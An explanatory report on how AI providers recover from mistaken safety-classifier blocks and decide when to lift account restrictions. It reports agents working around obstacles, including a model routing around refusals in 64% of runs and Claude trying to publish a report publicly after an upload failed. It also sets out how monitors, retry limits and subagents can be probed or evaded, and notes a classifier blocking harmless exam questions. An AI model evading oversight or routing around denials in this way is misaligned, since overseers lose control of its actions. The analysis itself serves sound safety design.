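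OpenAI calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool" and offers verified defenders a route to broader access. This route helps established security teams more than it helps students or hobbyists whose work looks suspicious but who have no organisation to vouch for them.

### Innocent users grouped with an attacker

Clusters can also connect people who have only a topic in common. After someone discloses a serious software flaw, thousands of administrators may ask how to find it on their servers. A class of security students may attempt the same exercise on the same evening. An attacker may be among them and may send almost identical requests.

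The instructions for the second model in Brown's system increase this risk. They describe repeated offensive steps across sessions as strong evidence of systematic misuse, and they tell the model to refuse when several sessions together reveal a coherent attack. The refusal falls on whoever made the latest request, so a student could be denied an answer because of evidence from strangers' sessions. The prompt warns that its policy is conservative and may harm legitimate defensive work. It also tells the model not to refuse merely because a request mentions vulnerabilities or security exercises, which should prevent some of these errors.

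Connecting evidence across users can reduce refusals in harmless conversations. In the heavier traffic, the clustering monitor caught 85% of campaigns while refusing in 4.3% of harmless conversations. The ordinary monitor had to refuse in 9.01% to catch the same share. The extra evidence let Brown's team use a less aggressive setting. But the harmless conversations were mostly ordinary coding and web tasks, so the result doesn't establish the same benefit for security students or administrators.

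A better second check would assess whether the new request advances the suspected attack and whether anything besides similarity connects its sender to the earlier requests. A shared payment method, a shared verified user identifier or the reuse of an unusual file would be stronger evidence than a shared topic. None of these proves that two people are working together on an attack, since colleagues can share all three.

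The provider can then vary its response with the strength of the link. If one verified user has received A and B, the provider may be justified in refusing C, even in a new session. If A and B went to unrelated accounts whose questions merely look similar, the provider should review C more closely but not refuse it on similarity alone. It should also keep any mistaken link out of the user's permanent risk record, or it may treat the user's next harmless request as suspicious because of what someone else asked.

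## How can a session continue after a block?

Some of a check's flags will be wrong no matter how much evidence it uses, and someone then has to get the agent working again. Depending on the product, they can edit the transcript, move the work to another model, skip one action, ask a person to review the problem or return to an earlier point in the session.

Suppose a coding agent is tightening a web server's settings, a job of about 200 steps. The developer sends messages before steps 1, 61 and 121. At step 130, the agent changes a test database with a shell command. At step 150, it prints the server's list of blocked addresses, and a safeguard wrongly flags the list as hacking material.

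### Removing or rewriting the flagged passage

If the list is already in the transcript, the developer's program can delete it and resend the rest. The agent keeps nearly everything it has learned, and the classifier no longer rereads the list.

However, if the program removes the command as well as its output, the agent has no record of running it and may run it again, which would bring the list back. It is safer to replace only the output with a note, such as "17,000 addresses, saved in blocklist.txt. Search the file instead of printing it."

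The program also has to find the passage that caused the flag, because a refusal from Anthropic's API doesn't identify it. If a session is blocked at step 150, the newest tool result is the obvious place to look. But if the provider has tightened its classifier since the session was saved, the cause could be in any of the 150 steps. The program could find a single cause in about eight attempts by repeatedly halving the range of steps to search, but the provider could mistake this series of slightly altered requests for an attacker testing the classifier's limits.

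#### Anthropic's limits on edits

Anthropic now restricts changes to earlier parts of a conversation. When Claude reasons before it answers, the API returns the reasoning as an encrypted "thinking block". The program calling the API sends the block back with later requests so the model can build on it. According to Anthropic's help-centre article *Preserved thinking*, people who wanted to copy Claude's abilities could get the model to print its reasoning by editing the text before a block. The API therefore checks that the instructions, tools and messages before each block haven't changed. The rule applies to every API account on Fable 5.2, and to accounts created since 31 August 2026 on several other recent models.

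The effect of an edit depends on where the flagged passage is. No thinking blocks follow the list at step 150, so the program can replace the list without invalidating any. If the passage had entered at step 40, an edit would invalidate all the thinking blocks from the next 110 steps. The API would then return an error unless the program removed those blocks or told the API to drop them. Retrying the same request would not clear the error, so an old recovery routine that deletes a flagged turn could replace a refusal with a different permanent failure.

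Anthropic's developer documentation, *Preserved thinking*, has a related rule for secrets and planted instructions. A developer who removes such text should also remove every thinking block after the point where it first appeared, probably because the later reasoning may repeat the text or rely on it.

Removing thinking blocks leaves the agent with its messages and tool calls but without some of the reasons behind them. A past bug in Claude Code repeatedly dropped earlier thinking blocks, and Anthropic reported that Claude kept working with less and less memory of why it had chosen its course. Users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices. Removing the blocks once should do less damage than removing them repeatedly.

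The extra computing cost is small by comparison. If 220,000 tokens follow the edited passage, reading them from the provider's cache costs about 4 cents, while processing them again at the normal input price costs $1.76. These figures use the Fable 5.2 prices in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*.

### Clearing the history

A program can delete the whole conversation instead of searching for the passage. Anthropic's sample code for handling a refusal does this by replacing the list of messages with an empty one.

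The user may lose very little when a block ends a short chat. The coding agent would lose its plan, its test results and any limits the developer had set, but its changes to the files and the database would remain. An agent that starts again in this half-finished project might repeat the database change or undo an edit whose purpose it doesn't know.

A handover note reduces this danger. It should state the goal, the developer's limits, the finished work and every change outside the project's files. The program can update the note during the session, so nobody has to write it from a transcript that the model can no longer read. The developer should copy the limits word for word, since a consent check may depend on exactly what the user authorised.

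In Claude Code, a user who has cleared a conversation can return to it from the "rewind" menu until they close the program or resume a different session. This restores the lost work, but also the flagged passage.

### Replacing the history with a summary

A summary keeps some of the work without the whole transcript. Anthropic lets Claude Code users summarise everything before or after a chosen message and say what the summary should focus on. The user chooses when to do this but doesn't directly control what is kept, because a model writes the summary.

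The request for a summary can fail for the same reason as the original request, because the summarising model has to read the list. To avoid this, the program could first replace the list with a note, or it could use a model with different safeguards. Anthropic's API offers a form of compaction that summarises older turns and keeps the most recent ones word for word. In the example, this would preserve the list because it is in the newest turn.

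Even a successful summary can carry the flagged content forward, either by copying some of the addresses or by describing them in a way that sounds worse than the list itself, such as "collected 17,000 attacker addresses for the next stage". Little direct evidence exists on how often this happens. Anthropic's rule about removing later reasoning reflects a similar problem, in which deleting a passage leaves behind text that the model wrote after reading it.

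It would be better to instruct the model to record that a blocklist exists, where it is and why the agent needed it, without copying any addresses. The agent could still bring the list back by accident, because Claude Code keeps the original messages in the saved session so that Claude can look up details later.

### Falling back to another model

Fallback leaves the transcript unchanged and sends the refused request to another model, usually a less capable one. Anthropic's apps do this by default, but API developers have to turn it on. They can let Anthropic choose the second model or name up to three from a list that Anthropic permits. Only a refusal by a safety classifier triggers the switch, so an overloaded server or a rate limit on the first model still produces an error.

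Suppose the program sends the transcript, including the list, to Fable 5.2. Fable writes "I've found the blocklist. Next, I'll", and then a classifier stops it. If the program is streaming the answer, the API closes the unfinished text and inserts a marker that names the policy category, Fable, and the model that will take over. It then passes the conversation to that second model. In Anthropic's apps, the second model is Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology or the development of frontier language models.

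Opus 4.8 receives the text that Fable had written and continues from there, but it doesn't receive Fable's hidden reasoning or unfinished tool calls. If the program isn't streaming, the API leaves out the partial answer and Opus starts over. When there is no fallback, Anthropic advises developers to discard partial output.

When the program sends its next request, it has to treat the parts of this mixed answer differently.

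| Part of the answer | What to do with it |
|---|---|
| Visible text from either model | Keep it |
| The marker between the models | Keep it in exactly the same place |
| Fable's thinking blocks before the marker | Drop them |
| Fable's calls to tools that the developer's program runs, before the marker | Drop them |
| Calls to tools that Anthropic runs, before the marker | Keep those with a result and drop the rest |
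| Everything after the marker | Keep it |

Under the rule for tool calls, a program that runs each call as soon as it arrives could carry out an action just before the block and then drop the call from the transcript, leaving the second model with no record of the action. It would be safer to run calls only after the answer is complete.

Developers can also write the retry themselves. Anthropic's *Fallback credit* describes a refund for the cost of loading the transcript into the second model's cache. The developer has to claim it within five minutes and send the refused conversation unchanged, apart from any partial answer for the second model to continue. A developer who removes the flagged passage before retrying therefore loses the refund.

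Continuing the partial answer also matters when Anthropic's servers have already run a tool, because starting over could run the tool again and charge for it twice.

Anthropic sets each model's safeguards according to what the model can do, so Opus is allowed to answer some requests that Fable isn't, although Opus has its own safeguards and may refuse too. A less capable model also gives a malicious user less help. But fallback isn't available for every category. If a classifier detects an attempt to extract Claude's hidden reasoning, the API returns the refusal instead of falling back to another model.

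#### Sticky routing

If every later request went to Fable first, the classifier would probably refuse each one because of the same list. To avoid this, the API records which model answered and sends further requests in that conversation directly to Opus 4.8 for about an hour, if they also have fallback turned on. Anthropic calls this sticky routing. The record contains the model's name and a hash of the conversation's opening, but not the messages themselves.

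This saves time and spares the user a series of refusals, but it also lets one false positive affect work unrelated to the flagged passage. At two steps a minute, an hour covers 120 steps, so the less capable model in the example would do all 50 remaining steps, including harmless edits to the README.

After the hour, the API can try Fable again. If the list is still in the transcript, the classifier may flag it again and start another hour on Opus. Developers also can't rely on the full hour, because Anthropic describes the routing as best-effort and warns that the API may try the original model at any time.

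The apps have no such time limit. After a switch, the model selector stays on Opus for the rest of the conversation unless the user changes it back. Anthropic says editing the previous message before returning to Fable often helps. Users can also turn off automatic switching. A block then pauses the conversation until they edit the message or choose another model.

A developer may not notice that the model has changed. Requests that go straight to Opus under sticky routing don't produce a new marker, because no model has refused them. To find these requests, the program has to check the API's record of which models ran. A team that watches only for errors could see its agent perform worse without knowing why.

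#### What has changed for Fable 5.2

Anthropic's main page on refusals lists Fable models only up to 5.1, but according to the migration guide, Fable 5.2 handles refusals the same way and uses the same policy categories. Fable 5.2 can fall back to Opus 4.8 or Opus 5, but not to Opus 5.5.

The main change affects repairs to the transcript, since the check for edits to earlier messages now covers every account. Neither of the permitted fallback models can read Fable 5.2's thinking blocks. The API omits these blocks when it sends the conversation to Opus, and Fable can use them again later if the program has kept them. But the program has to drop reasoning that comes before the marker in a mixed answer.

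According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, Opus 5.5 falls back to Opus 4.8 for offensive cybersecurity and to Opus 5 for certain requests in biology and model development.

### Denying one action and continuing

A check that runs before an action can stop it without ending the session. If Claude Code's auto mode had blocked the command at step 150 as too risky, the agent would have received the denial and the reason as a tool result. The transcript would contain the command and the denial but not the list, because the command would not have run.

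Anthropic tells the agent to respect the block in good faith and look for a safer way to do the job, without trying to get around it. Here, the agent could count the addresses without printing them. Anthropic says that a false positive usually leads to one retry.

It can be dangerous for an agent to look for another way to finish a task. In one case inside Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site instead. Anthropic reports that auto mode blocked this and asked the user what to do. An agent that treats a denial as a technical obstacle might make the same kind of mistake.

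OpenAI has tested what its models do immediately after Codex's reviewer denies a command. The agent could stop, look for a safer alternative, retry a similar command or exploit a weak configuration to avoid the reviewer. OpenAI counted the last two as failures. It reports that Astra never tried to circumvent the reviewer.

When the agent reaches auto mode's limit of three denials in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to asking the user for approval. If the agent is running unattended, Claude Code ends the run instead. According to third-party documentation from Arantic, any allowed action resets the count of consecutive denials, and auto mode can resume once the user approves the action they are asked about.

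Whether a false positive reaches the first limit depends mostly on how the agent responds. Suppose auto mode wrongly denies 0.4% of harmless actions. If the agent keeps trying nearly the same command and each retry has an 80% chance of another denial, about 40% of harmless 200-action sessions will reach three in a row:

1 − (1 − 0.004 × 0.8²)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.40.

If the agent changes its approach and the chance of another denial falls to 10%, the figure is below 1%. The limit of twenty denials matters much less for isolated mistakes, because if 0.4% of actions are wrongly denied, reaching it would take 5,000 actions on average.

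The limits help against an agent that keeps trying to do something harmful, but they leave the decision to a person who may approve almost anything. Anthropic's paid testers performed worst late in a session, which is also when an agent is more likely to have reached twenty denials. Ending an unattended run is safer, but it can waste a whole night's work.

Some unattended runs don't use this system. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, runs started with the command `claude -p` begin in manual mode unless the developer selects another mode.

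### Pausing for review

OpenAI's misalignment monitor gives the decision to a person earlier. It watches Astra models for signs that the agent has misread the user's instructions in a serious matter, such as sending sensitive data or deleting something. A flag means that someone should look at the agent's actions, not that the user has broken a rule or that the agent has made a mistake.

When the monitor pauses a conversation in ChatGPT or Codex, the user can open a page called "Review findings". OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* advises the user to compare the findings with what they asked for and to check the agent's recent changes and tool calls. If the actions were safe and the option is available, the user can let the task continue. The whole transcript stays in place, and the monitor remains active and can pause the task again.

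On mobile devices, and for customers whose data OpenAI doesn't retain, the conversation may instead end without a detailed explanation or any way to resume it.

Continuing after a block is harder in the API than in the desktop apps. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* explains that the monitor can stop a conversation automatically only if the program uses persisted reasoning, OpenAI's compaction or a continuous connection called a WebSocket, which let OpenAI recognise later requests as part of the same conversation. For other requests to the same interface, the monitor can send an alert but can't stop the work. It doesn't cover the older Chat Completions interface.

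After a stop, the API returns an error with the code `misalignment_policy_violation`. OpenAI tells developers to save the records and show the problem to whoever is responsible for the task, and not to retry automatically. The API has no general way to resume the conversation. In the example, after a mistaken stop at step 150, the developer would have to start a new session from the files and whatever notes the program had kept.

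A pause also can't prevent everything, because the monitor runs alongside the agent instead of approving each action first. The agent may already have sent the data or deleted the file by the time the monitor raises a flag. An alert that marks a request as paused shows only that OpenAI has registered the block, so the developer still has to check whether the agent stopped.

A reviewer might pay more attention to a rare pause than to the hundredth permission prompt. Claude Code users approve nearly every permission prompt, but Anthropic reports that they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. This is weak evidence about safety, since people reject plans for many reasons, but it suggests that they don't approve everything by habit. The main drawback of pausing is the wait. If the monitor pauses a task at 1 a.m. and the developer returns at 8 a.m., a false positive delays the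 task by seven hours.

### Checkpoints and rollback

Rollback returns the session to a point before the flagged passage appeared. Claude Code saves a checkpoint before each user message and keeps file snapshots for the 100 most recent checkpoints. The user can restore the conversation, the files or both.

| What the user restores | Conversation | Files | Flagged passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation and files | Returns to the earlier point | Tracked edits return to the earlier point | Leaves the context |
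| Conversation only | Returns to the earlier point | Stay as they are | Leaves the context |
| Files only | Stays as it is | Tracked edits return to the earlier point | Stays in the context |

Restoring only the files therefore doesn't help with contamination. Anthropic points out that rewinding files through its agent software leaves the full conversation in place.

Claude Code creates a checkpoint at each user message, not at each agent step. In the example, the last checkpoint comes before step 121, so the developer loses 30 steps of conversation to remove one list. If the developer had sent only one message at the start, rolling back would lose all 150 steps. After restoring the conversation, Claude Code puts the old message back in the input box, where the developer can add an instruction not to print the blocklist.

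Rollback also can't undo most effects outside the tracked files. Claude Code doesn't track file changes made by shell commands, other programs or, in most cases, subagents (separate agents that do part of the work). The test database from step 130 would keep its new structure. Restoring the transcript also wouldn't take back an email the agent had sent or code it had published.

An incomplete rollback can be worse than none, because it removes the agent's memory of something that happened. The restored agent might make the database change a second time. If the action were a payment instead of a change to a test database, the user could pay twice. A program should therefore keep a log of outside actions that survives a rollback, and give the agent the relevant entries before it continues.

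### Isolating risky material in a subagent

If the developer can predict which material might trigger a block, the main agent can have a subagent read it. The subagent works in its own conversation, and according to Anthropic, only its final message returns to the main agent. In the example, a subagent could examine the blocklist and report, "The file contains 17,000 addresses and 212 duplicates." If a classifier blocked the subagent, the flagged material would not be in the main agent's transcript.

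This protection depends on how the subagent starts and what it passes back to the main agent. A "forked" subagent begins with a copy of the main conversation, including anything already flagged there. An ordinary subagent starts without that copy, but it could still quote the risky material in its final message or save it in a file that the main agent later opens.

If auto mode's check on the subagent's work finds a problem, Claude Code adds a warning to the final message but keeps the work. This lets a session continue after a false positive, although the main agent still receives a result that may contain planted instructions.

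Each subagent also needs its own way to handle refusals. The API's fallback setting doesn't carry over to model calls made inside a tool, so a subagent can fail even when the main agent has a fallback. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) shows developers how to configure a switch to Opus 4.8. According to Hyrax (2026), a software company's blog that quotes the guide, only the subagent whose request is refused switches models, while the rest of the session stays on Fable. This limits the effect of a false positive much better than moving the whole session to Opus.

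Isolation also makes decomposition attacks harder to detect, because no single subagent's transcript shows how the parts fit together. A misuse check therefore needs a record that covers all the subagents.

### The options for one false positive

The table applies each option to the mistake at step 150. The denial stops the command before it runs, and the subagent has to be set up before then. The other options apply only after the agent has printed the list.

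| Option | What stays in the context | What the task loses | Who decides | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the list with a note | Everything except the list | Almost nothing | The developer or their program | The program removes the wrong passage, or the agent prints the list again |
| Clear the history | Nothing, unless the program adds a handover note | The findings and reasoning of 150 steps | The developer or their program | The agent repeats or undoes earlier work |
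| Summarise the history | A short account | Exact wording and many details | The developer starts it, and a model chooses the content | The summary repeats the list or omits a limit |
| Fall back to Opus 4.8 | Everything, including the list | Fable's abilities and reasoning for the last 50 steps | Anthropic's system, if the developer has turned fallback on | Each return to Fable triggers another refusal |
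| Deny the command | Everything so far, plus the denial | One command | The classifier, then the agent | Repeated attempts end an unattended run |
| Pause for review | Everything, if the product allows the session to resume | The time until someone responds, or the whole conversation in the API | The user | Nobody is there, or the user approves without looking |
| Rewind to before step 121 | The first 120 steps | 30 steps of conversation | The user | The agent doesn't know that it has already changed the database |
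| Read the list in a subagent | The subagent's final message | Direct access to the list | The developer or the main agent, in advance | The final message quotes the list |

Denying the command disturbs the task least because it keeps the list out of the transcript. If the list is already there, replacing it with a note preserves more of the work than clearing, summarising or rewinding the session. Fallback is better for an unattended run because nobody has to identify the flagged passage.

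A developer can combine the two by letting Opus finish the current step and then replacing the list before returning to Fable. It is best to do this soon, because each new step can add reasoning that depends on the old transcript, and a later edit would invalidate that reasoning too.

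## When should a restriction be lifted?

Even after the agent is working again, the provider still has to decide whether to restore its user's full access. In the blocklist example, Opus 4.8 can finish the job tonight, but the provider may still have a flag on record and may treat the developer's next security question more strictly.

A provider that lifts a restriction too early gives an attacker another attempt, but one that waits too long keeps restricting a harmless user because of a mistaken flag. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI warned that its safeguards could slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks and tasks that don't seem related to cybersecurity.

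### Weighing the two mistakes

Suppose a service has 100 attackers and a million harmless users. Its check flags 98% of the attackers and 0.1% of the harmless users, so the service restricts 98 attackers and 1,000 harmless users. Even with this accurate check, only about 9% of the restricted accounts belong to attackers.

Let *p* be that share, *H* the expected harm from giving an attacker another attempt, and *C* the cost of keeping a harmless user restricted for the same time. On average, the restriction is worth keeping only if

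*pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*.

With 98 attackers and 1,000 harmless users, *H* has to be more than about ten times *C*. *H* is easily that large for help with a biological weapon, but may not be for a suspicious shell command. The provider can also gather evidence that changes *p*. The grounds for restoring access differ mainly in how much of this evidence they supply.

### Why retries need a limit

If a check misses a harmful request with probability *m*, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one miss in *n* attempts is

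1 − (1 − *m*)ⁿ.

With a miss rate of 2%, the chance of at least one miss is 5.9% over three attempts and 33% over twenty. To keep the chance below 10%, the provider could allow up to five attempts.

Real attempts are not independent, which can help or hurt the attacker. A classifier will usually give the same verdict on the same text, so resending a blocked request gains little. In the extreme case, 2% of harmful requests always pass and the rest never do, so twenty identical retries are no better than one. But an attacker who learns from each refusal can succeed more often than the formula predicts. If the miss rate starts at 2% and rises by two percentage points with each attempt, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is 27% instead of 10%.

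Measured attack success also depends heavily on the number of attempts. The security company Gray Swan tested OpenAI's models on 1,810 attacks that planted instructions in material an agent would read. According to OpenAI, the estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent and all scenarios equally hard, the success rates per attempt would be only 0.6% and 2.1%. A provider that tested each attack once could easily underestimate the risk from repeated attempts.

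Some retries come from the agent, not its user. In another OpenAI test, agents ran into obstacles such as access errors and content policy restrictions. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around them in 64% of runs, compared with 19% for Astra. Auto mode's denial limits deal with this kind of persistence within a session. An account-level limit must count identical retries once, as proposed earlier. Otherwise, an agent that keeps retrying could use up its user's allowance in a minute.

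The provider also has to decide when to reset the count. A weekly reset slows an attacker down but doesn't stop them. Three attempts a week is 156 a year, and at the original miss rate of 2%, there is a 96% chance that the check misses at least one. A count of all flags that never resets would eventually lock out almost everyone. If a check wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless requests, someone who makes 100 such requests a day will reach three flags in about six days.

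### OpenAI's temporary checks on accounts

In early 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model with high cybersecurity capability and sent suspicious traffic to the less capable GPT-5.2. Affected users could regain access by verifying their identity. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* acknowledged that this wouldn't suit everyone and announced a plan to move from account-level to request-level checks "in most cases".

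OpenAI still used account-level checks when it released GPT-5.6. According to a help article from that rollout, the content of the current request or response could trigger an additional check, and so could a high volume of recent cybersecurity or biology requests that OpenAI's systems classified as potentially risky. In the second case, the check could run on every request from the account to GPT-5.6 Sol or Terra, whatever the subject. OpenAI also planned to apply these checks across products, so that activity in Codex could affect a conversation in ChatGPT.

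The extra checks ended once recent activity no longer met the criteria and a temporary period had run out. New activity that looked risky could extend the period, so OpenAI gave no fixed duration. Users could report a mistake with the thumbs-down button, but this didn't lift the checks immediately.

For most people this restriction was mild, because answers that passed the check were only delayed. The delay matters more in long agent sessions. If each check took ten seconds, a session with 200 requests would take 33 minutes longer. A user could retry on GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster and less capable model without these extra checks. Someone who audits servers every day might stay restricted indefinitely, because their ordinary work could keep extending the temporary period.

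A later version of the article, OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, omits the passages about accounts and describes only checks on individual requests. However, OpenAI's September system card shows that the company still restricts accounts. Automated checks now scan messages in every conversation, and a second model examines those flagged as relevant to biology or cybersecurity. If an account reaches a risk threshold, OpenAI may add monitoring, block a wider range of requests, ask the user to apply for verified access, or suspend the account.

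#### Seven days, or for good

OpenAI's rules for customers who build on its API depend on the subject. After suspicious activity on its cybersecurity models, OpenAI may temporarily revoke a customer's access. A customer who can't wait until a seven-day period ends can ask support to restore access sooner.

OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes rules that currently apply to risky biology and chemistry. An organisation that repeatedly reaches a high risk threshold gets errors and a warning email. If the activity continues, usually for more than seven days, the organisation loses access to GPT-5. For an individual end user, OpenAI may first hold back the answer while it runs more checks. If it is highly confident of a violation, it blocks the user's identifier from all future requests, and it says it "cannot currently unblock" identifiers.

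A person whom OpenAI blocks by mistake therefore needs a new identifier from the company whose product they use. But OpenAI asks those companies to stop blocked users from opening new accounts. Following this advice strictly helps keep attackers from starting again, but it also closes the only way back for innocent users.

### Charging for refused requests

Anthropic discourages repeated attempts partly by charging for them. Besides the biology refusals mentioned earlier, it bills for two other kinds of request that a classifier stops before the model writes anything: those that could help develop competing frontier language models, and those that try to extract Claude's hidden reasoning. Without the charge, an attacker could test thousands of wordings for free, limited only by how fast an account can send requests.

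The obvious objection to charging for refusals is that users also pay for false positives. Anthropic charges only in categories where it has measured few false positives, which excludes cybersecurity. But those few can still fall on a small group of people, such as virologists. If a refused request then goes to a fallback model, the user pays for both the refusal and the second attempt.

A badly worded template could also be expensive. Refusals for extracting reasoning usually come from prompts that ask Claude to put its thinking in the answer, for example in a "reasoning" field a developer has added to the output format. If the developer's program sends that template with every request, each refusal costs money until someone finds the cause.

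Because the charge is per token, it also penalises a long harmless session more than a short malicious probe. Suppose input costs $8 per million tokens. A 500-token probe then costs 0.4 cents, so an attacker could send 10,000 of them for $40. A single false positive late in a 220,000-token session costs $1.76, or less if the provider can read the transcript from its cache. The charge probably works better against people who copy a model's abilities, because they need many answers.

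Some users think one of the billed categories shouldn't exist. When Anthropic agreed in June to make Fable 5's limits on frontier-model development visible instead of silently reducing the quality of its help, Willison (2026) welcomed the change but wrote that dropping the category would be much better. Users who share this view are paying for the enforcement of a rule they oppose.

Refunding the charge when a reviewer overturns a flag would answer part of the objection. Charging only after several different flagged requests in the same category would spare most people who trigger a classifier once.

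### What evidence justifies restoring access?

*Elapsed time* is the weakest evidence for lifting a restriction. If the service in the example lifted every restriction after a week, it would restore access for all 1,000 harmless users and all 98 attackers. A week without incident is weak evidence of innocence because an attacker can wait too. As with the decaying risk scores discussed earlier, a period that suits most users can still be wrong for both a busy security engineer and a patient attacker. The great advantage of a time limit is that nobody has to apply, so it also helps people who don't know how to appeal.

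*A second, more careful check* can separate the two groups within seconds. For some higher-risk uses, OpenAI monitors patterns in the model's internal activations. If these patterns suggest that harmful content is coming, OpenAI pauses the answer while a separate check examines the content, then blocks or resumes it. The user may notice only a short delay.

Suppose a second check clears 90% of the harmless accounts in the example and wrongly clears 5% of the attackers. It restores 900 harmless users and about five attackers. Among the accounts that remain restricted, the share of attackers rises from 9% to 48%. But seven of the 100 attackers are now unrestricted, up from two. These figures hold only if the second check doesn't repeat the first one's mistakes. If the same security vocabulary causes both checks to flag harmless users, the second will clear far fewer of them.

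*Human review* is more practical for the 193 remaining accounts than for the original 1,098. A reviewer can consider evidence that may not appear in the transcript, such as a contract, a support ticket or the ownership of a server. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes a similar arrangement, in which a limited number of conversations that suggest serious real-world harm go to an in-depth investigation with structured risk criteria. But reviewers need access to the flagged content. Amazon's Bedrock platform doesn't yet support human review of automated flags, so Anthropic makes its verified cybersecurity access available there only to customers with a special exemption from data retention.

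An appeal lets the user supply missing facts. OpenAI asks for the exact message, the time, the request ID and a short description of the task that leaves out sensitive details. An appeal is useful if the user can show that they own the server they were auditing. A plausible explanation alone is weaker evidence, because the 2025 espionage group also claimed to be doing defensive work.

Appeals also depend on the user reaching the right person. In *False Positive Account Deactivation*, a user reports that OpenAI deactivated their organisation's account after they used Codex to write commands for moving their own servers. After replying to the safety team's email, the user asked for help on OpenAI's public forum, where another member explained that the forum generally doesn't handle account problems. This is only the user's side of the story, but it shows how someone with no support contact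 can lose time before anyone considers the evidence.

### Verified access

Verification adds evidence about who is asking and why. It can also make retry limits harder to evade, because a new verified identity is harder to get than a new email address. But it doesn't show that a particular action is harmless, and an attacker may steal a verified account, so Anthropic and OpenAI keep some safeguards after approval.

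Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three levels, called Defense, Red Team and Specialized Access. Applicants describe their security work and confirm they meet the security requirements for their level. Anthropic aims to respond within seven business days, and can later narrow or withdraw access. Individuals can get only Defense access, and need a paid plan. Anthropic may turn away organisations whose main business isn't defence against cyberattacks, and is more cautious about those that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Anthropic and the US government together review every application for Specialized Access.

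OpenAI's counterpart, now called Daybreak, began as Trusted Access for Cyber and has levels named Blue and Red. In OpenAI's tests, Blue access raised the share of exploit demonstrations that Astra completed from 2.4% to 92%. Security teams use such demonstrations to confirm that a flaw is real. The access didn't remove every limit, since Astra still fully completed only 3.5% of a broader set of cyber requests.

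The current rules are narrower than that test suggests. OpenAI now reduces refusals on Astra for Blue users only if their organisation is approved for Red, and individuals can't apply for Red. Individuals can use Blue access with GPT-6 Sol or Luna, but the newer GPT-6.2 models also require Red. Neither level covers work that a company's customers do through its product.

Individuals must be at least 18, live in a supported region, have an eligible paid plan and register a physical security key. OpenAI says in its troubleshooting guide that support staff can't override a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. OpenAI has removed some people's access because of a technical fault in its verification process. It apologised, but required them to apply again with no guarantee of approval.

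A restriction can also block the verification needed to lift it. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI's Cyber-Safety Model*, reports that the verification process has at times been blocked for accounts flagged by mistake. The source is a personal blog, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens. Vaughan's advice to apply before access is urgently needed is still sensible, because approval can take several business days.

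| Ground for restoring access | What it shows | Whom it may exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | The account has been quiet, or has at least waited | People whose normal work keeps triggering the check |
| A second check | A more careful reading found no harm | People whose work misleads both checks |
| Human review | The activity makes sense in its wider context | Customers whose data nobody may inspect |
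| Appeal | The user has an explanation, perhaps with proof | People who can't find the right channel or document their work |
| Verified identity and purpose | A known person or organisation has a plausible need | Minors, people in unsupported regions, and many without an eligible plan or organisation |

A second check followed by human review is the fairest way to resolve a single mistaken flag, because it examines what happened. Someone moving a web server shouldn't have to qualify as a security professional to get an ordinary account back. Professional verification makes more sense for people who regularly need help that the provider would otherwise refuse.

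### Cleaning the context and keeping the record

A provider can also keep the record of a flag separate from the agent's working context. The developer's program removes the flagged passage from the transcript so that the agent and its checks can continue without rereading it. The provider keeps a short record of the flag's category and time, the suspected goal, the number of distinct attempts, and the result of any review.

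Neither the agent nor other customers should be able to read this record. Reading "this user may be planning an attack" could make the agent refuse harmless work. The safeguards and authorised reviewers need access, and the user should be told enough to challenge the record. In a related practice, OpenAI can restrict customers whose prompts it doesn't retain when suspicious activity passes a threshold, which implies that it keeps some count across requests.

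Because the restriction and the record are separate, they can also expire at different times. A developer could regain full access after a day while the provider keeps the attempt count for a year. The provider would consider the count only if a later request served the same suspected goal.

#### A mistaken flag

In the blocklist example, the program replaces the list with a note, and the record links the flag to a possible attack on the listed addresses. The next request, an edit to the README, is unrelated to such an attack, so it goes ahead normally. If the agent later proposes to scan some of the addresses, the provider runs a second check. When a reviewer confirms that the developer was auditing their own server, the provider marks the flag as mistaken and stops counting it.

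This works only if the check considers whether a past flag is relevant to the current request. If every flag in the record makes every later request look more suspicious, the record contaminates later decisions just as the transcript did, except that the user can't delete it. Long retention also requires a working appeals process. Without one, a security engineer could accumulate a year of mistaken flags on the same kind of work that no one has reviewed.

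#### A patient attacker

Suppose an attacker already has pieces A and B of a harmful task and can ask for C three times, with a 2% chance of success each time. After three refusals, the provider sends any further request for C to a reviewer. The attacker clears the conversation, waits and tries again with different words.

| What the provider keeps | Attempts at C in a year before review | Chance of at least one success |
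|---|---|---|
| A count that resets every week | 156 | 96% |
| A count that resets every 30 days | 36 | 52% |
| A count kept for the whole year | 3 | 5.9% |
| A count kept for the year, but the attacker has seven unlinked accounts | 21 | 35% |

The figures again assume that attempts are independent, so an attacker who learns from refusals would do better. They also assume that the check recognises each reworded request for C as another attempt at the same thing. Cleaning the context removes little that the provider needs in this case, because the evidence that matters is in the record. Attackers who use extra accounts are harder to deal with, and the provider may have to reserve the most dangerous help for people whose identity it has verified.

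## How should persistence and recovery be tested?

A good recovery procedure lets a developer who was flagged by mistake get back to work without helping a patient attacker. A test that scores single prompts can't measure either outcome, because both depend on what happens after the flag.

In *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, for example, a tester sent 120 harmless exam questions to Fable 5, each in a fresh session. The classifier blocked 43, including all 15 on high-school biology, but none of the 15 on computer security. The security result would mislead anyone planning security work, since Anthropic tells such users to expect high fallback rates. Exam questions about security contain little of the code, commands and logs that fill an agent's transcript. And because each question had its own session, a block could never affect the next question.

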